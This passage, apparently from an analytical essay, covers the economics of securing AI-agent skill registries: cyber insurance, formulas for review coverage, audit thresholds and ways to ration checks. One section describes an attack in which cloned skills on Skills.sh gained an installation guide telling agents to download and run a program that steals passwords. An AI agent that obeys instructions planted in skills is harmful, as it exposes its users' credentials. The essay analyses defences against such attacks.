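Software has already caused losses like this. In 2017, attackers put the NotPetya malware into an update of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. NotPetya spread around the world, and the US government put the damage at about $10 billion. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, another case of silent cover. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, and the dispute lasted until 2024.

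A faulty update can do similar damage without an attacker. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the failed CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, and that insurance covered only 10% to 20% of that loss.

Firms that use agents could also have losses at the same time because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out, most agents depend on models from a few companies. If one model starts obeying a new kind of hidden instruction, firms with completely different components could all have losses on the same day. The paper's worst-case scenario has about $100 billion in direct losses. It still argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards, and that governments may have to help with the largest losses.

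### Do insurers make their clients more secure?

Companies have bought cyber insurance for more than 20 years, so its record gives some idea of what insurers of agents might achieve, though the evidence is mixed.

Insurers have changed what some companies do. After ransomware claims surged in 2020 and 2021, US cyber insurance prices more than doubled within a year, according to an index by the broker Marsh. Many insurers also began to refuse applicants that didn't use multi-factor login, so companies that had put it off for years had to introduce it.

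Some of the controls insurers ask about seem to go with fewer losses. In 2023, Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Clients that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off functions they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have had an incident. Those using multi-factor login were only about 1.4 times less likely to have had one. Careful companies tend to do many things well, so other practices may explain part of these differences.

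*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019), which examined more than 100 policies filed in the United States, is less encouraging. Some insurers adjusted the price for a client's security practices, but many charged a flat rate or based the price mainly on the client's size and industry, which gave the client no financial reason to improve. The insurers' questionnaires also included few questions about the security of outside suppliers. That gap would matter even more for agents, because every third-party skill adds another supplier.

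*Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Insurers lacked good data on losses, and they could lose customers by setting strict requirements when competition was strong.

Questionnaires also depend on honest and well-informed answers. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had reported using multi-factor login more widely than it did. Travelers found this out only after a ransomware attack, so its requirement hadn't prevented the loss, and the manufacturer ended up without cover.

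An insurer of agents could check more than this at little cost. Its clients' agents could send it a daily list of installed components and versions, which it could compare with scan results and known malicious skills. It could then charge more for unreviewed components or refuse to cover them. A firm with 20 skills might remove three that it hardly uses if each added $36 to the premium. This would discourage insured companies from installing unreviewed components, but many of the people who download free skills from a public registry have no policy to reprice.

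## What happens to coverage when components grow faster than the money for checks?

When listings grow but the budget for checks doesn't, a registry can check only a smaller share of them. Xiong and Zhang make this point about ClawHub, whose listings grew by 95% in the 91 days to 22 June 2026. On a fixed budget, the share of skills ClawHub could review to a given depth would have fallen by almost half in that time.

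### A formula for count coverage

count coverage = budget ÷ (cost per check × components × checks per component)

The budget and the number of checks must cover the same period, which is a year in the examples below. Suppose the number of components in a registry quadruples, each component needs 50% more checks, the cost per check halves, and the budget grows by 50%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
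| Budget | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost per check | $50 | $25 |
| Components | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Checks per component | 2 | 3 |
| Count coverage | 10% | 5% |

Coverage halves, even though checks are cheaper and the registry spends more on them. The budget would have to triple to keep coverage at 10%.

Under the formula, a component counts as covered only if it gets every check it needs that year. The registry could instead check components only once and ignore their updates. That would raise coverage from 5% to 15%, but many of the results would describe versions that people no longer use.

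### Three growth scenarios at two depths

The three scenarios for ClawHub's growth give very different results for cheap and expensive checks. The calculation compares a language-model review with an hour's human review, which is the cheapest kind of human audit. It uses these assumptions:

| Assumption | July 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Listings | 68,000 | 114,500, 188,000 or 2,176,000 |
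| Re-checks per listing per year | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Language-model review | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Human review | $60 | $60 |
| Yearly budget for language-model review | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Yearly budget for human review | $500,000 | $750,000 |

The budgets are invented, and so is the fall in the price of a language-model review. First checks of new listings are left out.

| Scenario | Re-checks needed a year | Coverage by language model | Coverage by human review |
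|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 161,000 | 100% | 5.2% |
| Growth flattens | 271,000 | 100% | 4.6% |
| Steady additions | 446,000 | 100% | 2.8% |
| Repeated doubling | 5.2 million | 15% | 0.24% |

Language-model review falls behind only if listings double every six months. Even then, full coverage would cost about $516,000 a year, less than this registry already plans to spend on human reviewers. Holzbauer and colleagues ran a shallower check, comparing skills with the code repositories around them, for about a cent per skill. At that price, the $75,000 budget would pay for all 5.2 million re-checks.

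The share of components reviewed by people falls in every scenario. Reviewing every component would cost $27 million a year with steady additions and $309 million with repeated doubling. The same budget would cover one thirty-third as many components if each received a $2,000 professional audit instead of the hour's review. Catalini and colleagues call the part of AI's work that people can afford to check the "verifiable share", and argue that it will limit how much of that work is useful.

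### Which components are worth checking?

Since nobody can afford a human audit of every component, a registry needs a way to choose. A check is worth its cost to users as a group if

installs × chance of harm × chance of detection × loss per install > cost of the check

Suppose 0.3% of components are harmful, a check finds 70% of those, and each install of a harmful component costs the user $500. A check then saves $1.05 per install on average. A $100 check pays for itself after about 95 installs, and a $10,000 audit after about 9,500.

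The 0.3% is the share of automated "malicious" verdicts in Koc and colleagues' data. The 70% and the $500 are guesses. The thresholds change a lot if any of these numbers is wrong.

| Assumption changed | Saving per install | $100 check pays above | $10,000 audit pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.05 | 95 installs | 9,500 installs |
| 2% of components are harmful | $7.00 | 14 | 1,430 |
| The check finds 22% of harmful components | $0.33 | 300 | 30,000 |
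| Each harmful install costs $50 | $0.11 | 950 | 95,000 |

"Installs" here means future installs, because a check can't prevent a theft that has already happened. A new skill with no users may therefore be worth checking if many people are likely to install it. An old skill with 50,000 past downloads may not be worth checking if hardly anyone installs it now and its existing users won't update it.

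A cheap check also changes which components are worth an expensive one. By the earlier estimate from Yang and colleagues' results, a language-model reviewer would flag about 4,430 of ClawHub's skills, about 192 of them malicious. The chance of harm among flagged skills would be 4.3%, so a $100 human check would pay for itself above seven installs. Among the skills that passed, the chance of harm would be about 0.02%, and the same check would need about 1,300 installs to pay for itself. The 1,300 figure assumes that people would still find 70% of the attacks the model missed, which may be optimistic.

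Reviewers' time is therefore usually better spent on a little-known flagged skill than on a moderately popular one that passed. *Beyond Maliciousness*, which couldn't afford to scan every listing, similarly left the most popular skills out of its sample because other people were already examining them.

### Why use coverage falls more slowly

If a registry checks its most popular components first, use coverage falls much more slowly than count coverage. The size of the difference depends on how concentrated installs are. A common approximation is *Zipf's law*, under which the second most popular item has half as many installs as the first, the third has a third as many, and the *n*th has 1/*n* as many. The share of installs that falls on the top *k* of *N* components is then

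(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)

Use coverage for the top 1,000 of 100,000 components is 7.49 ÷ 12.09, or 62%. If the registry grows to a million components and still checks only 1,000, use coverage is 7.49 ÷ 14.39, or 52%. Count coverage falls from 1% to 0.1%, but use coverage falls by only ten percentage points. To get back to 62%, the registry would have to check about 4,200 components, so it would need about four times the budget for ten times the listings.

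### How well does Zipf's law fit?

It fits ClawHub badly. The table compares its predictions with the downloads that Xiong and Zhang recorded for 65,175 skills in June.

| Most-downloaded skills | Share under Zipf's law | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 61% | 21% |
| Top 10% | 80% | 47% |
| Top 25% | 88% | 64% |
| Top 50% | 94% | 81% |

If downloads followed Zipf's law, ClawHub could cover about 61% of them by reviewing 652 skills, which would cost $39,000 at one hour per skill. Based on actual downloads, it would have to review nearly a quarter of the registry to cover the same share, which would cost almost $1 million.

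Automatic downloads may explain part of the gap. Skills in the less popular half of ClawHub averaged about 360 downloads each, which is a lot for skills that hardly anyone has starred or commented on. If programs that copy or scan the registry accounted for 300 downloads of every skill, the top 1% of skills would have about 31% of the remaining downloads and the top 10% about 64%. Nobody has measured how many downloads are automatic, so this is a guess.

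Older package registries don't settle whether a short list of popular components will cover most use, even when most components are rarely used. *SpellBound* (2020) found that over 93% of packages on each of npm and PyPI had fewer than 350 downloads a week. But *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) found that the 20 most popular packages had nearly 6% of downloads on npm and 33% on PyPI. Zipf's law predicts 25% to 30% for registries of their size.

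Few skills on Skills.sh have enough installs to justify a human check. *SkVM* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 89% of the site's 89,280 skills had fewer than 86 downloads, below the 95 installs needed to justify a $100 check. Checking the other 11% at that price would cost at most about $980,000. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, only 755 of 62,219 skills had more than 1,000 installs. Even a $2,000 audit takes about 1,900 installs to justify, so fewer than 755 of those skills would qualify.

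More skills may pass the 95-download threshold over time. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) used a later collection from the same site, in which 58,311 of the 123,319 English-language skills had at least ten downloads a week. A skill with ten downloads a week reaches 95 within ten weeks, but its author may well have updated it by then, and the new version would need its own check.

MCP servers look more concentrated. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found that servers published by registered companies offered under 5% of 177,436 tools but had 58% of 78 million downloads. Those downloads cover only the fifth of servers that the researchers could match to npm or PyPI packages. They exclude remote servers and include repeated installs by the same developer.

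### Cloned skills with 1.7 million installs

A registry that relies on popularity to decide when to check a component can also check at the wrong time. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who, on 2 July 2026, cloned the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name. Three days later the clone's skills appeared on Skills.sh, and one already showed 2,264 installs. Its files were still exact copies of the real ones, so even a perfect audit would have passed them.

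On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and access keys. The skills were on the site's trending list that day. By 2 August their install counters totalled more than 1.7 million, and several were near 300,000 each.

These counters don't show how many people the attack harmed, because they count installs and many of the skills referred users' agents to one another. But even if only one install in 100 came from a separate user, that would be 17,000 users, well above the threshold for a $10,000 audit. A registry that ranked skills by popularity would have chosen the right ones to audit. To catch the attack, it would also have had to repeat the audit after 11 July and open the installation guide, because the main skill files looked harmless.

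An attacker who can fake downloads can also waste a registry's money. If the registry audits everything with more than 9,500 installs, each harmless skill with faked popularity costs it $10,000. *Skill Constellations* (2026) offers a way to decide what to check that may be harder to fake. It ranked GitHub repositories by how often others had already copied skills from them, and this identified four times as many later copies as ranking by stars did. A few repositories accounted for almost all the spread, so checking those could protect many others.

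### Ways to ration checks

A registry that can't check everything has to decide which components to leave unchecked. The table gives rough costs for a registry with 68,000 skills, at $60 per human review and 2.37 re-checks a year.

| Method | Yearly cost | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of 1,000 skills | $142,000 | Authors left off the list, and users with unusual needs |
| Queue | Nothing beyond the existing budget | New authors and the people waiting for their skills |
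| Fee that covers human re-checks | $142 for each author's skill | Authors of free skills |
| Refundable deposit of $100 | About $4 in lost interest per skill, plus the cost of disputes | Authors with little money, or whom the registry wrongly accuses |
| Random audits of 5% of skills | $204,000 | Users who install a bad skill before its audit |

*An approved list* works best for a company, which can choose from the skills its staff need. *@skills* estimates that an agent can reliably pick from fewer than 100 installed skills without being told which to use. Re-checking 100 skills would cost a company about $14,200 a year. A public registry has more varied users, but it could start with the kinds of skill people install most. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, found that web-search skills made up 1.4% of listings on Skills.sh, and their averages imply that these skills had about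 12% of installs. Reviewing all 567 web-search skills once would cost $34,000.

*A queue* works only if reviewers can keep up on average. The $500,000 budget pays for 8,333 human reviews a year, but ClawHub gets about 75,000 new listings. After one year, 66,700 skills would be waiting, and the newest would wait eight years. Apple's reviewers face a much smaller imbalance. Uploads also arrive in bursts. Ling and colleagues recorded 8,857 new skills on Skills.sh on 25 January 2026, enough to occupy nearly five reviewers for a year.

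Xiong and Zhang recommend using scan results to decide which skills human reviewers check first, and showing users what kind of review each skill has had and when. A "not yet reviewed" label costs almost nothing and lets cautious users wait without making everyone else wait.

*A fee* is the only method here that makes the budget grow with the number of components. If every component brings in the same fee, the number of components cancels out of the formula:

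count coverage = fee ÷ (cost per check × checks per component)

A fee of 47 cents per skill per year would pay for language-model re-checks of every skill, no matter how many there were. A $142 fee for human re-checks would probably lead authors like Dana to move their skills to GitHub. Coverage on the registry would rise when they left, but the people using those skills would be no safer.

*A refundable deposit* costs honest authors less. If all 68,000 skills stayed, the registry would hold $6.8 million, and 4% interest would bring in $272,000 a year, more than eight times the cost of re-checking the whole registry with a language model. Deposits would also make it expensive to reserve names in bulk. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity found hundreds of empty packages that attackers seemed to be keeping for later.

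Random audits deter attackers only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. If a registry audits 5% of skills and detects 70% of the harmful ones it audits, an attacker has a 3.5% chance of being caught with each skill. With a $100 deposit at stake, the attacker's expected loss is $3.50. Only a penalty of about $2,700 would deter an attacker who expects to steal $95.

Random audits do much better against attackers who publish in bulk. If an attacker publishes 100 harmful skills, the audits have a 97% chance of catching at least one, and the registry can then examine the rest if it can tell that they belong to the same person. The audits also reach unpopular skills, including any that an attacker keeps just below the popularity threshold for a check. They would also give the registry a rough estimate of how many skills are harmful, based on the roughly seven that 3,400 audits would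 find at the assumed rates.

### Ways to need fewer checks

Registries could share the results of their checks. In *GitSkills* (2026), 50.5% of the skill files collected from GitHub were exact copies of another file in the collection. Checking each distinct file once would save a quarter of the checks if those copies came in pairs, and up to half if they came in larger groups. The saving depends heavily on the collection, since Jia and colleagues found almost no exact copies on SkillsMP. A shared result also has to cover the whole folder. The cloned Paperclip skills would have passed if a registry had compared only their main files with the originals.

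Sharing findings from checks may save more than sharing approvals. On 13 July, outside researchers caught a package that the same attacker had put on PyPI less than two hours earlier. Zenity Labs found that the package sent stolen passwords to the web domain that appeared in the skills' installation guide. Searching its listings' files for that domain would have cost Skills.sh far less than an audit, and could have found the malicious skills nearly three weeks before their removal.

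Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the infrastructure for checking AI's work as a public good, because everyone can use a result once somebody has paid for it. The risk is that everyone also relies on any mistake in that result. If ten registries accept the same mistaken approval of a harmful skill, the skill reaches the users of all ten.

Narrower permissions reduce the harm from unchecked components, because an agent's permissions set how far a malicious skill can reach (*SoK*, 2026). Suppose an agent maker limits what skills can reach, and this cuts the loss from a harmful install from $500 to $50. If 0.3% of skills are harmful, users save $1.35 per install on average. A check that finds 70% of harmful skills would save them only $1.05 without the limit, and the limit applies to every skill, however many there are. The limit also raises the number of installs at which a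 $100 check covers its cost from 95 to about 950, so fewer skills need one.

The agent maker pays for strict limits once, but users lose some convenience. Xiong and Zhang found signs that 58% of ClawHub's readable skills run shell commands and 57% use the network. Under strict limits, many of those skills would stop working or keep asking the user for permission. Demand is also moving towards more powerful tools. *How are AI agents used?* reports that tools that change things, rather than only read or analyse them, rose from 27% to 65% of MCP downloads in 16 months.

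Permissions also can't prevent a skill from misusing access it needs. Even if Omar restricted receipt-filer to his receipts folder, it could still leak the receipts unless the agent also controlled where the skill could send data.
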